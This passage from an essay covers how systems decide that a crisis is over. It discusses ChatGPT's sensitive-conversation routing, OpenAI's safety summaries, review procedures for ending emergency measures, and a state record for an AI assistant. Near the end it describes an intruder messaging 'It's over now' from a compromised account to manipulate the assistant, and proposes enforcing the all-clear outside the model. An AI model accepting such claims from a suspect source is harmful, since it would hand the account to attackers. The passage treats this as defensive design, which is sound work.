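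Later that month, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, explained the system in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that ChatGPT decides whether to switch models message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that users can find out which model is active by asking. He gave no condition for returning to the usual model. If ChatGPT makes a new decision for each message, the stricter mode ends at the first message that doesn't trigger it.

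OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations several times. In October it began sending the sensitive parts to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) then reported that an update to the default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. In December, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped sending sensitive queries to its reasoning model, partly because the newer GPT-5.2 Instant handled them better. When the same model answers every message, observers can't see a switch back to the default model, and when the caution ends depends on how the model interprets the conversation.

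Deciding message by message avoids leaving someone in the stricter mode indefinitely, but it can end that mode too soon. Suppose a system recognises 80 percent of the messages from a person in distress, and its errors are independent. Over ten messages, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one goes to the ordinary model. An off-delay, such as requiring several calm messages before switching back, would reduce these lapses. ChatGPT's router also takes the earlier conversation into account, which should have a similar effect but could keep the stricter mode on after the person has recovered.

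OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations that ChatGPT has been able to use in later ones since May 2026. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time", and mental health experts advised on that limit. The announcement doesn't specify how long the notes are kept or mention any way for signs of recovery to have them removed sooner.

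OpenAI reports that these changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. The tests of safe responses used difficult cases, as did the tests for the October update. OpenAI says the error rates from the October tests do not represent ordinary use.

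None of these figures measures how well ChatGPT recognises that a danger has passed. They don't show how long its caution lasts after a person recovers, how often it ends while the person is still in danger, or how the words "I'm fine now" affect it. Research on refusals has a similar gap. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies measure refusals one turn at a time.

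Researchers could fill this gap with sets of matched conversations that all end with the same ordinary question, such as how to take a common medicine. The first version would contain no sign of danger, the second would contain a danger followed by good evidence of recovery, and the third would contain a danger followed only by a claim of recovery. A good system would answer the second version much like the first but be more careful with the third. Varying the number of turns before the question would show how long the system stays cautious.

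### Writing the end criterion in advance

Officials can limit several of these errors by defining the end of a crisis in writing before it begins, or at least before anyone is tired of it. The criterion should state which signals count, how long they must be absent, what shows that the monitors are working, and who decides. It should also include examples of borderline reports, because a reviewer can widen the meaning of "suspected case" without changing the rule's wording.

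A colleague can check whether a reviewer's definition of a case has shifted by mixing old reports into the reviewer's weekly pile. If the reviewer now flags 8 of 50 reports they dismissed at the height of the crisis, the definition has probably widened. If the reviewer misses old reports that turned out to be real cases, it may have narrowed.

A criterion can also turn out to be wrong, as when Ebola returned through survivors. Officials need to be able to change it, but they should record the reason and have someone else approve the change. Otherwise, they will find it easiest to see flaws in the criterion when they dislike the result.

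### Reviews that ask for reasons to continue

Emergency measures can persist because nobody has scheduled a decision about them. A fixed review date solves this if those who want to continue the measures have to give a reason. They should say what danger remains, what signal it would produce, and by when. If they can't name such a signal, they should consider an inspection or lifting some of the measures instead of waiting longer. A probability of danger that is still above the agreed threshold is reason enough to continue.

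Waiting for a scheduled review adds some delay. If the evidence becomes sufficient on a random day, a weekly review adds three or four days on average and a monthly one adds about 15. Officials can avoid most of this delay by also holding a review whenever the written criterion is met. If a review doesn't take place, measures that are easy to reimpose can lapse automatically, but an evacuation order should stay in force until someone has examined the evidence.

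At least one reviewer should be someone who did not raise the alarm, because the person who raised it may want to see it justified. The person paying for the measures may also be biased, since they may want the alarm to end. Suppose each of two reviewers would wrongly approve 10 percent of premature all-clears. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 1 percent. If they read the same misleading summary, both could approve as many as 10 percent. The second reviewer should therefore see the original data and write down a probability before hearing the first reviewer's opinion. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and on failures like the one at El Chichón.

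### Keeping a record of the current state

A language model should not have to work out from a long conversation whether a crisis is over. The company in the earlier example could keep a separate record, with a time and a source for every claim.

| Time | Claim | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09.10 | An intruder is using the account | Login monitor | Administrator confirmed it at 09.25 |
| 13.15 | "It's over now" | Message from the same account | None |
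| 14.05 | The intruder no longer has access | Administrator | Access log shows that all sessions have ended |
| 14.20 | The login monitor is working | Test login | Monitor reported the test |

A single line above these entries would give the current state, such as "under observation since 14.20, next review at 18.00". The assistant would receive this line and the latest entries with every request, so it could identify that the 13.15 message came from the account under suspicion and that the later evidence came from someone else.

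Guo and colleagues' results support this design, since both large models answered every question correctly from a summary of the final state. But a program had computed those summaries, so they were accurate. In a real crisis, a person or another model has to write the record, and the assistant may repeat any mistakes in it. The full history should therefore remain available to the reviewer, even if the assistant doesn't receive it.

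A correct record also doesn't guarantee correct action. Dokme and Heck built a controller that checks a model's database query against the user's requests and corrects the parts that seem wrong. The share of exactly correct queries rose from 32 to 62 percent, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 27 to 37 percent.

For a decision as important as unlocking an account, the company should enforce the state outside the model. The assistant can propose an all-clear and list the entries that support it, but the password system should refuse a reset until the administrator changes the state. The intruder might still persuade the assistant that the danger is over, but would not get the new password.
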